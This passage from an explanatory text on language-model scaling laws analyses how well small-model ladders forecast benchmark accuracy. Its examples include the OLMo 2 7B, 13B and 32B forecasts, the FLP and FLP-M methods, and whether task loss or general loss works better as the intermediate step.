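Bhagia and colleagues published the constants of every fitted curve with their forecasts, so a reader can redo the forecasts and find where each one went wrong. The forecasts are for models in OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its training data and code along with its models.

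### The ladder and its targets

The team trained models of four sizes, each from scratch at four training lengths. The shortest runs used 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb, and the others used 40, 100 and 200.

| Parameters | Tokens in shortest run | Tokens in longest run | Share of ladder's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 38 billion | 2% |
| 370 million | 7.4 billion | 74 billion | 6% |
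| 760 million | 15 billion | 152 billion | 24% |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 256 billion | 69% |

The sixteen runs took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs in total. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the runs at the largest size used most of the compute. The longest 1.3-billion-parameter run used 38% of the total.

The two main targets are a 7-billion-parameter model trained on just under 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The ladder used 3.2% as much compute as the 7B model, 1.3% as much as the 13B model, and a little under 1% as much as the two combined. A later version of the paper adds a 32B model trained on 6 trillion tokens, and the same ladder used 0.45% as much compute as that model. Ai2 trained the 32B model by scaling up the recipe of the two smaller ones, according to its *OLMo 2 32B* (2025).

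These forecasts extrapolate far beyond the ladder. The 7B model has about 5 times the parameters of the ladder's longest run and was trained on about 15 times the tokens, which comes to about 80 times the compute. The 13B model used 200 times the compute of that run, and the 32B model used nearly 600 times. The 7B and 13B models, at roughly 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, are also more overtrained than anything in the ladder, though the 32B model, at about 190, is not.

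Meta's small runs had differed from Llama 3 405B in data mix and in how far the learning rate fell. Bhagia and colleagues removed most such differences between their small models and their targets. The ladder uses the same data mix as the targets, and each run's learning rate follows a cosine curve that reaches 10% of its peak at the end of the run. Ai2 had stopped the first stage of the 7B model's training at 3.9 trillion tokens, before its schedule was complete, so the team trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to 10% of its peak. They also used versions of both targets from before Ai2's second stage of pretraining, which uses more specialized data, so the scores below are not those of the released models. The remaining mismatch is in peak learning rate, which falls as models get larger in the ladder but was three times as high for the 13B target as for the 7B.

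Ai2 had already released the 7B and 13B models when the paper came out in December 2024. The fit excludes these two target models, but nobody put the forecasts on record before the models were trained.

### Fitting the two curves

The eight benchmarks are the two ARC sets, MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. PIQA asks which of two ways of doing a physical task would work, and Social IQa asks about people's motives and reactions. All eight use ranked classification, with five worked examples in the prompt. The team dropped BoolQ and Winogrande because scores on them did not rise steadily within the ladder. That rule is fair because it uses only the small models' scores, but it limits the results to benchmarks with a visible trend.

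The first stage is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for L(N, D), applied to task loss in bits per byte. Each benchmark gets its own five constants, fitted to sixteen points, one for each finished run. To reduce noise, the team averaged the loss over each run's last five checkpoints. The fit minimizes the Huber loss between the logarithms of predicted and actual task loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. This limits how far a single odd run can pull the curve. The fit also forbids negative constants, so the strange E of 0.00 for CommonsenseQA is the lowest value allowed.

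The second stage is a sigmoid with four constants. Rearranged to match the sigmoids in earlier sections, it is

Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the floor, b + a is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. The floor is fitted rather than fixed at chance level, and it isn't always close to it. It is 26% for MMLU, where chance is 25%, but 35% for ARC-Easy, where chance is also about 25%, and 14% for CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%.

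For the second stage, the team used about 1,400 checkpoints from throughout the sixteen runs, not just the final ones. Intermediate checkpoints would distort the first stage's fit, because the learning rate is still high halfway through a run and the loss is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. The second stage uses only pairs of loss and accuracy, and the team found that intermediate and final checkpoints fall on the same curve. A single formula predicting accuracy directly from N and D could not use this extra data. The team discarded the first 10% of each run and smoothed the rest with a moving average over five checkpoints. Neighboring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, so the 1,400 points contain much less information than 1,400 independent points would.

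Finally, they added one artificial point, with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. The point is logically correct, because a model with zero loss on every right answer is certain of all of them. They added it to keep the fit from degenerating when the small models are noisy or have barely begun to do well. On MMLU, for instance, the longest 1.3-billion-parameter run reached only about 36%. The ladder data cover the bottom of the S-curve and give little indication of where the top should be. The fitted ceilings are 99% or 100% on all eight benchmarks.

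### Size and data instead of compute alone

The MMLU fit gives a rough estimate of the error from ignoring overtraining in the first stage. The 7B target used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, enough to train a 37-billion-parameter model on 740 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. The published formula gives a task loss of 0.753 for the 7B model and 0.733 for the larger one, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in accuracy.

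Using L(N, D) instead of L(C) improved some forecasts and worsened others. When the team switched to L(C), the error in forecast MMLU loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3% for the 7B model and from 0.2% to 5.2% for the 13B model. The HellaSwag forecasts also got worse. But the 7B error fell from 7.0% to 2.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 13.3% to 5.3% on ARC-Easy. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the relative error was less than one percentage point lower with L(C) for both targets, even though L(C) fitted the ladder models less closely on every benchmark.

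So the support for L(N, D) comes from the theory and from the results on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks with by far the most questions. I don't think the averages count against it, because nearly all of the compute-only version's advantage comes from the two ARC benchmarks, and the fitted constants below suggest that their L(N, D) fits went wrong in a particular way.

### The MMLU forecast for the 7B model, worked through

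With the published constants, the first stage for MMLU is

L(N, D) = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

The 7B model has 6.89 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. The size term comes to 0.208 and the data term to 0.095, so

L = 0.208 + 0.095 + 0.45 = 0.753

The size term is more than twice the data term, as one would expect for a small model trained for a very long time. The second stage is

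Acc(L) = 0.26 + 0.74/(1 + e^(4.83(L − 0.62)))

At a loss of 0.753, this gives 51.5%. The model scored 49.0%, so the forecast is 2.5 points too high. But Bhagia and colleagues report a forecast of 48.4%, which is 0.6 points too low.

Rounding explains the discrepancy. The paper prints the exponents to two decimal places, so 0.23 could stand for anything from 0.225 to 0.235. Because N is in the billions, N^0.005 is 1.12, and an exponent of 0.225 would make the size term 12% larger. Under the sigmoid, a forecast of 48.4% corresponds to a loss of about 0.79, which is 0.04 above the result from the rounded constants. Rounding in both exponents and in E could together shift the loss by more than that. Reproducing a forecast from published scaling constants can therefore require more digits than the paper prints.

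The forecast is good. Assuming that the 7B model would only match the best model in the ladder would have given an error of 13 points. But the MMLU result warrants some caution because it is partly a product of selection. The team tried other losses as the middle step and kept task loss largely because it gave the lowest MMLU error on these same two targets.

### How an error in loss becomes an error in accuracy

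In the worked example, a shift of 0.04 in loss moved the forecast by about three points. The slope of the sigmoid determines this exchange rate. Let p be how far accuracy has risen from floor to ceiling, as a fraction:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Differentiating the sigmoid gives a slope of −a·k·p(1 − p), so for small errors

accuracy error ≈ a·k·p(1 − p) × loss error

The product p(1 − p) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 1/4, so the steepest possible slope is ak/4. Near the floor or the ceiling, p(1 − p) approaches zero, and even a large error in the loss forecast has little effect on the predicted accuracy.

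For MMLU, the maximum slope, ak/4, is 0.74 × 4.83/4, or 0.89, so a loss error of 0.01 bits per byte can change the accuracy forecast by at most about 0.9 points. At the 7B model's position on the curve, p is about 0.3 and the slope is about 0.75. The loss forecast was 1.3% too high, or 0.010 bits per byte, which should lower the accuracy forecast by about 0.8 points. The sigmoid overestimated accuracy by a fraction of a point, which partly offset this, and the net error was 0.6 points.

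HellaSwag has a much steeper sigmoid, with a k of 12.74 and a maximum slope of 2.3. The 7B model is well past the midpoint, where the slope is about 1.6, still twice that of MMLU. The accuracy forecast holds up because the first stage predicted HellaSwag loss closely. The loss forecast was off by only 0.3% for the 7B model, which adds about 0.3 points of error to the accuracy forecast, and by 1.2% for the 13B model, which adds about 1.1 points. If the 7B loss forecast had been off by 7%, as it was on ARC-Challenge, that error alone would have put the HellaSwag accuracy forecast off by nearly 8 points.

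The reverse happened on CommonsenseQA. The loss forecast for the 7B model was 11.7% too low, but the accuracy forecast was only 3.1 points too high because the benchmark's sigmoid is very flat, with a maximum slope of 0.48. The effect of a relative error in loss on the accuracy forecast depends on the sigmoid's slope at that point.

### Results on the eight benchmarks

These are the forecast and actual accuracies, in percent. Bhagia and colleagues list seven benchmarks for the 32B model, without MMLU.

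| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual | 32B forecast | 32B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 | – | – |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 45.4 | 53.2 |
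| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 66.8 |

The forecasts for the 7B and 13B models were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks, with an average error of 1.1 points. The average error on the other four was 6.9 points. ARC-Challenge, the benchmark Meta chose for its single published forecast, had the largest errors, at 10.4 and 11.1 points. Over all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model.

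The next table gives the size of the error in forecast task loss for both targets. It also divides the 7B model's accuracy error between the two stages, as the first section did for its invented target. The paper gives several of these errors without a sign, so their signs here come from the fitted curves. A minus sign means the stage made the accuracy forecast too low.

| Benchmark | Loss error, 7B | Loss error, 13B | Points from first stage, 7B | Points from second stage, 7B | Total, 7B |
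|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.2% | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.2% | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.7% | +1.1 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 3.6% | −4.0 | +2.8 | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 18.5% | +3.8 | −0.7 | +3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.9% | −1.1 | −4.1 | −5.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 16.0% | −4.2 | −3.8 | −8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 9.4% | −5.7 | −4.7 | −10.4 |

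The Social IQa forecast looks less impressive here than in the first table. It was within 2 points because a 4-point error in one stage was partly cancelled by an error of nearly 3 points in the opposite direction in the other. On MMLU and HellaSwag, each stage was accurate on its own, which is better evidence that the method worked.

CommonsenseQA shows a limit of task loss itself as a predictor of accuracy. Calculated from the published errors, the actual task loss was about 0.80 for both the 7B and the 13B model, yet accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.1%. The first stage, with E at 0.00, had predicted that loss would keep falling.

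### Where the ARC forecasts went wrong

On both ARC benchmarks, the first stage predicted too high a loss and the second stage predicted too low an accuracy for a given loss, so both errors lowered the accuracy forecast. For the 13B model on ARC-Challenge, the forecast was 11.1 points too low, with about 7.6 points coming from the loss forecast and 3.5 from the second stage's sigmoid.

The fitted constants suggest what happened in the first stage. For ARC-Challenge, the exponent on model size is 0.79, compared with 0.23 for MMLU. An exponent that high makes the size term shrink quickly. At 1.3 billion parameters the term is already down to about 0.04 bits per byte, so the formula leaves almost no room for a larger model to reduce the loss. The forecasts therefore rise only from 51.5% for the 7B model to 53.6% for the 32B model, while the actual scores rise by nearly 5 points.

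ARC-Easy is a clearer failure. The forecast loss can never fall below the fitted E, which is 0.56, but the actual loss was about 0.53 for the 7B model and about 0.51 for the 13B model. The sigmoid converts a loss of 0.56 to an accuracy of about 79%, so the chained formulas can't forecast a higher accuracy for a model of any size, yet the 7B model scored 84.6%.

A developer might treat a high exponent on N as a warning, but not as proof of a poor loss forecast. OpenBookQA has an exponent of 0.69, yet its loss forecasts were accurate to about 1%. Most of the error in its accuracy forecasts came from the sigmoid.

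The fit to the ladder did not indicate that the ARC-Challenge forecast would be poor. Its average error on ARC-Challenge loss was 0.48%, almost the same as the 0.46% for MMLU, but the loss forecast for the 7B model was five times worse. Bhagia and colleagues link the weak forecasts to noise, since the ARC and OpenBookQA results fluctuate more from one checkpoint to the next. Noise in the ladder may well have distorted the fitted constants, but noise in the target models' results can't be the main cause, because random fluctuations of about a point don't produce a ten-point shortfall, let alone three in a row. Using general loss as the middle step avoids most of the ARC error but makes the forecasts for some other benchmarks less accurate.

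### The 32B model

On the seven benchmarks available for all three targets, the average error rose only from 4.3 points at 7B to 4.7 at 13B and 5.8 at 32B, although the 32B model used seven times the compute of the 7B model. Errors on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points. Bhagia and colleagues conclude that the same ladder can be used reliably for much larger models.

Simply predicting that the 32B model would score the same as the 13B model would have beaten the ladder on all seven benchmarks, with an average error of 2.0 points. Scores were changing slowly by then, so closeness alone is a weak test of a forecast. This simpler prediction does require a finished 13B model, which takes about 77 times as much compute as the ladder, but a developer who has one should at least include it in the fit, as Meta did with Llama 2.

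The appendix's percentage errors for this model also need careful reading. The appendix lists 24.6% for ARC-Challenge because it divides the error by the forecast. Dividing by the actual score, as the paper does elsewhere, gives 19.8%.

### How small the ladder can be

To find out how much compute the forecasts need, the team refitted the 7B forecast many times, starting with the run that used the least compute and adding the others in increasing order. With the full ladder, the relative error on MMLU accuracy was 1.3%. With a ladder using 0.1% of the target's compute, roughly the first six or seven runs, it was about 12%, or 6 percentage points. On most other benchmarks, error also tended to fall as compute increased. The ARC forecasts got slightly better with less compute, but they were so poor that this is weak evidence for using a smaller ladder.

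Bhagia and colleagues then varied model size and training length separately. Adding larger models to the ladder reduced the prediction error on most benchmarks, while adding longer runs made little difference apart from a slight improvement on MMLU. This is surprising because the target model was trained on 28 times the rule-of-thumb number of tokens, so one might have expected the longer runs to matter most. They recommend prioritizing larger models over longer training when the budget is fixed.

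Dropping the four longest runs would cut the ladder's compute by more than half. But a developer can't keep only the shortest runs. If every model is trained on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, and the fit can't separate the effect of data from the effect of size, as a forecast for an overtrained model requires.

### Why the multiple-choice format broke the sigmoid

All of these forecasts are for ranked classification. Developers usually report MMLU in multiple-choice format. The ladder fails in that format because every ladder model scores around chance on every benchmark, so the second stage has no rise in accuracy to fit.

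The team therefore looked at checkpoints of the target models themselves. Multiple-choice accuracy stays at chance early in training, rises sharply over a short period, and then climbs slowly. The sharp rise comes at about the same time on all the benchmarks, around step 70,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 for the 13B model. This shared timing suggests that the models are learning a general skill, answering with the right letter, rather than knowledge of any one subject.

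The two jumps occur at similar amounts of compute, about 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. Both points are approximate, so their agreement may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a ladder would need a run with about six times the compute of its current largest one to show any sign of the jump.

Task loss, measured on the text of the correct answer, doesn't reflect the new skill. As task loss falls, accuracy stays flat, then rises almost vertically, then climbs gradually. A sigmoid has one steep section with matching bends on either side, so it can't fit a sudden jump followed by a long climb. The curves for the 7B and 13B models also differ, so the same task loss corresponds to different accuracies in the two models.

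The workaround fits a separate sigmoid for each target model, using only checkpoints from the slow climb. For the 7B model, these came from steps 170,000 to 450,000 of 928,000, and for the 13B model, from steps 50,000 to 150,000 of 596,000. Applying these sigmoids to the ladder's loss forecasts gave MMLU predictions that were off by 0.3 points for the 7B model and 0.4 for the 13B model.

Part of that accuracy again comes from errors cancelling out. Given the 7B model's actual loss, the sigmoid alone had a relative error of 3.0%, which is nearly 2 points on a score of around 60%. A bigger problem is that the developer must complete about half of the 7B model's training, or a quarter of the 13B model's, before the fit is possible. That takes 15 to 19 times as much compute as the entire ladder, and the forecast of the run's final result comes too late to inform the decision to start it.

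## Task loss or general loss as the middle step

To work as the middle step of a forecast, a loss must follow a trend in compute, or in model size and data, that a developer can extend from small models to the target model. It must also determine accuracy, so that two models with the same loss get about the same score.

The middle step should be predictable from training compute and should predict benchmark accuracy. These requirements can conflict. Accuracy itself would meet the second requirement perfectly, but on many benchmarks small models' accuracy shows no trend to extrapolate. General loss falls smoothly with scale because it averages over a large amount of text, most of which has little to do with any given benchmark. Task loss is more closely related to the benchmark but noisier, because it may average over the answers to only about a thousand questions.

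### Three losses on the OLMo 2 ladder

Bhagia and colleagues compared three losses using the same OLMo 2 ladder and targets: task loss, which they used in their main forecasts; general loss on C4 web text; and task cross-entropy, which also takes the wrong options into account. For the 7B model, the average absolute error over the eight benchmarks was 2.2 points with C4 loss, 3.6 with task loss (compared with 3.8 in the main forecasts) and 5.3 with task cross-entropy.

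C4 loss won on average, but task loss had the smallest errors on MMLU and HellaSwag, and the team kept it largely because of MMLU. There is a reasonable case for giving these two benchmarks extra weight. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and HellaSwag about 10,000, while ARC-Challenge has about 1,200 and OpenBookQA 500. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

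√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the 7B model, that comes to about 0.4 points on MMLU and on HellaSwag, 1.4 on ARC-Challenge and 2.2 on OpenBookQA. A one-point advantage on MMLU is therefore stronger evidence about a method than the same advantage on OpenBookQA.

But this can't explain the ARC errors. The forecasts from task loss missed the 7B model's ARC-Challenge score by 10.4 points, or about seven standard errors, and its ARC-Easy score by 8.0 points. Those two errors total 18.4 points, more than the errors of the C4 forecasts on all eight benchmarks combined (8 × 2.2 = 17.6 points).

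The number of questions in a benchmark probably matters more for measuring the ladder models than for measuring the target. With task loss, each benchmark needs its own first stage, and on a small benchmark noise can push the fit toward implausible constants, such as the exponent of 0.79 for ARC-Challenge. With C4 loss, all eight benchmarks share one first stage, and the loss it fits has very little noise. The results therefore weakly support using task loss for large benchmarks and general loss for small ones. The support is weak because the team compared the losses on the same targets it was forecasting. A developer could choose between the losses without looking at the target by testing how well each one forecasts the largest ladder models from the smaller ones.

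### What the wrong options do

Task loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. On a question with two options, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give them 0.03 and 0.04. Its task loss is lower (5.1 bits instead of 5.6), but it gets the question wrong.

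This can easily happen because a wrong option is usually plausible text. As a model learns what kind of phrase should follow a question, it can raise the probability of every option. Schaeffer and colleagues found on several benchmarks that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. However, for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

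As the section on Llama 3 described, the correlation with training compute weakens when the right option's probability is converted to a share of the total for all the options, and weakens again when shares are converted to accuracy. The team checked whether the correlation weakened in the expected order across five measures, from the log-probability of the right option to accuracy, for different benchmarks, model families and summary statistics. The order held in at least 82% of cases, even though they counted ties as failures. One of the five measures, the Brier score, is the squared distance between the options' shares and a perfect answer. It changes smoothly, but its correlation with compute was slightly weaker than that of the right option's share. A smooth metric can therefore still lose correlation with compute if it includes the wrong options.

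### Why task cross-entropy did worse

Task cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the right option's share of the total probability given to all the options. In the two-option example, the small model's share is 2/3, for a task cross-entropy of 0.58 bits, and the larger model's is 3/7, for 1.22 bits. Guessing gives 1 bit. On a single two-option question, this measure determines whether the model answers correctly, since its answer is right if the value is below 1 bit and wrong if it is above.

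Average task cross-entropy over a benchmark doesn't determine accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has two questions with two options each. A model that puts a 0.51 share of its probability on the correct option in each question gets both right, with an average of 0.97 bits. A model with shares of 0.99 and 0.40 gets only one right, but its average is lower, at 0.67 bits. Even so, task cross-entropy reflects the competition between options, which task loss doesn't, and it gave a tighter second-stage fit in the OLMo 2 experiments.

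The chained forecasts were nevertheless worse, because task cross-entropy values fall in a narrow range. The first section's question about Earth's core shows how this can happen when losses are per byte, as they usually are in ranked classification. The four answers had losses of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 bits per byte. Converting these to probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives iron, the right answer, a probability of 30%, which is a task cross-entropy of 1.75 bits. The model got the question right, but its task cross-entropy is only 0.25 bits below the 2 bits from guessing among four options.

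Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 90% as task loss falls by 1 bit, or as task cross-entropy falls by 0.2 bits. A first-stage error of 0.01 bits shifts the predicted accuracy by 0.6 points when task loss is the middle step and by 3 points when task cross-entropy is.

The narrow range of task cross-entropy is a problem because the first stage's errors don't shrink in proportion. The wrong options add fluctuations of their own, and the weakest ladder models all have losses close to the value for guessing, which leaves little trend to fit. Scaling down the losses and errors together would do no harm. Dividing both by five, for example, would only make the sigmoid five times as steep. Task cross-entropy meets the second requirement better than task loss does, but the first one worse.

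### FLP: general loss and a straight line

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose general loss in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*. They named their method FLP, for FLOPs, loss and performance. They average the loss over held-out text from mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the general web.

The ladder has twelve models, from 43 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the public RedPajama dataset at about 185 tokens per parameter. The targets have 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first stage is a power law without a floor:

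L(C) = (C/C₀)^α

where C₀ and α are fitted constants and α is negative. The second stage is a straight line from loss L to score P:

P(L) = w₀ + w₁L

As in the OLMo 2 forecasts, the first stage uses only finished runs, and the second also uses checkpoints from partway through training. The team kept only checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance. This removes the flat bottom of the S-curve, and since on most benchmarks no ladder model is near the ceiling, a straight line can approximate what remains. The linear fits explained 93% of the variance on average across the six benchmarks, and sigmoid fits gave less accurate forecasts. The line predicts below-chance scores for the smallest models, which the team accepted because it wanted forecasts for large ones.

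The benchmarks were more varied than those for OLMo 2. ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and the reading test RACE are multiple choice. TriviaQA and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, require the model to write an answer. HumanEval is a programming test, and the team counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The relative error of the predictions was within about 5% on every benchmark for the 7B model and about 10% for the 13B model.

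These forecasts didn't extrapolate very far. The 7B target used 5 times the compute of the largest ladder model, and the 13B target used 10 times as much. For the OLMo 2 models of similar size, the factors were about 80 and 200. The whole ladder used 23% as much compute as the 7B target, while the OLMo 2 ladder used 3.2% as much as its 7B target.

Chen and colleagues trained the larger target model on the same 1.26 trillion tokens as the 7B model, which is only 97 tokens per parameter. The formula uses compute alone and was fitted to models at 185 tokens per parameter, so it should predict too high a loss for this less overtrained model. This may account for some of the difference between the 5% and 10% margins.

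The ladder also failed on MMLU, where every model up to 3 billion parameters scored at chance. Chen and colleagues instead used checkpoints of the 7B model to forecast the 13B model's score, with a relative error of 3.5%. This method requires training a model with half the target model's compute.

They also tried Meta's combination of task loss and a sigmoid on their own models, and it did not forecast well. They suggest that Meta succeeded because it could add Llama 2 models to the fit. The test can't show whether task loss was the cause, because the link function changed along with the loss. The OLMo 2 comparison is more informative on this point.

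### FLP-M: one loss per domain

Average loss over five domains predicts benchmark accuracy less well when the training mix changes. If a developer adds code to the mix, loss on code falls and loss on other text may rise. The average could stay the same while the model gets better at programming and worse at trivia.

To handle this, Chen and colleagues extended their method to FLP-M, which forecasts a separate loss for each of the five domains. The training data now came from two sources, general web text and code. If C_G is the compute spent on general text and C_C the compute spent on code, the loss on domain D is

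L_D = ((C_G + C_C)/c₁)^a × (C_G/c₂)^b × (C_C/c₃)^d

with six constants to fit per domain. The first factor depends on total compute and the other two on how the developer divides it. Averaged over domains and models, this formula had a relative error of 1.4%, compared with 2.9% for a power law in total compute. Taken literally, it breaks down for a mix without any code, because the last factor is then zero or infinite, even though the ladder includes such mixes.

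The second stage is a small neural network with the five losses as inputs and three hidden units. It has 22 adjustable constants, compared with two for the straight line. The ladder had six model sizes, from 120 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained at six shares of code from 0 to 50%, plus a 3-billion-parameter model at 30%. The targets were 3-billion-parameter models at the other five shares and a 7-billion-parameter model at 30%. Only the 7-billion-parameter model was larger than anything in the ladder, so most of the test covered new mixes at a size the ladder already included.

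FLP-M's errors were within 10% on most benchmarks, and it predicted accuracy better than the version with one average loss. The exception was TriviaQA, where errors were 20% to 30%. TriviaQA scores rise from below 12 at 1 billion parameters to above 28 at 3 billion, and the team attributes the errors to the lack of ladder models between those sizes.

The choice of link function mattered less than one might expect. The table gives relative errors for two versions of the second stage, both of which use the five domain losses.

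| Benchmark | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 11.8% | 8.6% |
| TriviaQA | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| HellaSwag | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| RACE | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| HumanEval | 12.0% | 14.3% |
| Average | 7.1% | 6.2% |

The network had lower error on four of the six benchmarks, but its lower average error depends on TriviaQA. Without that benchmark, the linear version would have the lower average, at 6.9% compared with 7.3%. The TriviaQA result also complicates the team's explanation of its poor forecast there. If these errors were measured using the targets' actual losses, as in the paper's main comparison of second stages, then the network could predict the TriviaQA score from loss almost perfectly, and most of the 20% to 30% error must come from the loss forecasts.

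Chen and colleagues also used FLP-M to search for better mixes. It predicted that a 1-billion-parameter model would do best on RACE with 1% code and on ARC-Challenge with 22%. When they trained models with those mixes, each scored higher on its benchmark than the models trained with the six original shares of code.

However, FLP-M forecast less accurately than plain FLP when the training mix was fixed. In that case, the five losses fall together as models grow, so four of them add almost no information. Each extra loss still adds its own forecasting error and makes it easier for the network to overfit.

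### Does one link hold across training datasets?

Gadre and colleagues had already found that models trained on C4 scored worse at the same C4 loss than models trained on other web text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which parts of a training recipe cause such shifts. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one factor at a time, while holding others fixed. For each recipe, they fitted a curve from general loss to task loss:

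L_task ≈ K·(L_general − E_general)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are the lowest losses a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ set the scale and shape of the curve.

Changing the training data greatly shifted the curve relating general loss to task loss. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture shifted it only slightly, even when the change was from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text through a running internal state. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect. These are the results for three Llama models with 417 million parameters, each after about 8 billion training tokens. General loss is averaged over five text datasets and task loss over five benchmarks.

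| Training data | General loss | Task loss | MMLU loss | PIQA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.18 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, web text filtered for educational value, has by far the lowest task loss, but a single link from general loss would rank the first two models equal and the third best. MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of the FineWeb-Edu model's lead over the C4 model, which is better on PIQA. So even a separate correction for each dataset would not work for all benchmarks.

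These results measure loss rather than accuracy, and small models can improve in task loss without scoring above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although the curve fits their task loss there well. For the step from task loss to accuracy, *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found a common trend across training datasets (see the section on Llama 3). Together, these results suggest that most of the shift occurs between general loss and task loss. This is a better argument for task loss than its MMLU result on OLMo 2, because a second stage that starts from task loss skips the step that depends most on the data.

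General loss can still be useful with a new dataset if the developer refits the link. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* uses 528 models trained on six datasets, one of them entirely code. In one experiment, the researchers used a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu to predict the task loss of an equally large model trained on another dataset, on which they had trained only eight small models. They paired small models of the same size and training length across the two datasets, fitted a curve, and applied it to the large model. The table gives the relative error in task loss for three inputs to the forecast, averaged over five new datasets.

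| Benchmark | General loss of paired model | Task loss of paired model | Compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% |

Task loss was the better input on HellaSwag and the worse one on ARC-Easy, as in the OLMo 2 forecasts. The researchers attribute task loss's large errors to noise, which affects both variables in the fit when one task loss predicts another. The humanities result differs from the OLMo 2 forecasts, in which task loss did best on MMLU. None of the inputs gave a good forecast for ARC-Easy.

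### Equal loss with unequal scores

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture and optimizer for efficiency alone, because models trained on the same data to the same loss perform alike. Lourie and colleagues agree that such models tend to perform alike but call the relationship "far from absolute", and work published in 2026 has added exceptions.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two designs for very deep networks and reports that, at one learning rate, the standard design had slightly lower training loss but the new one, Keel, had better benchmark results. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small during training. Lower loss usually went with better downstream performance, but three of five groups of models included cases where it went with worse performance.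 That study is about how well models adapt to tasks through further training, so these exceptions may not apply to the original models' scores.

Some apparent exceptions are too small to be strong evidence against a fixed link between general loss and benchmark accuracy. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter model with each of two optimizers. Their general losses differed by 0.017, but their average accuracies on seven tasks were almost equal, at 41.7% and 42.0%. On the curve that Gadre and colleagues fitted for RedPajama, a difference of 0.017 at a loss of around 3 corresponds to only about 0.3 points of average accuracy. A difference that small can't be measured reliably with seven noisy tasks, so this result is compatible with a fixed link.

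*Nexus* (2026) is a more direct challenge, because its method changes only the optimizer and aims to improve benchmark scores without lowering the training loss. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, downstream performance improved while the loss stayed nearly the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested conventional optimizer settings (two learning rates, two schedules and two values of weight decay) and warned that a different kind of optimizer might shift the curve.

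A forecast can remain accurate despite such a shift if the developer trains the ladder and the target in the same way, because the second-stage fit then accounts for the shift. The risk of error is greater if the developer uses older models to fit the second stage or changes the data mix partway through the target's training.

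## Which benchmarks follow a smooth trend: a 2025 reanalysis

Training the ladder and the target in the same way keeps the link between loss and accuracy stable, but its shape may still be impossible to extrapolate. To find out how often this happens, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for 46 tasks, using scores that Gadre and colleagues had already published. They judged that only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably.

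### Six kinds of trend

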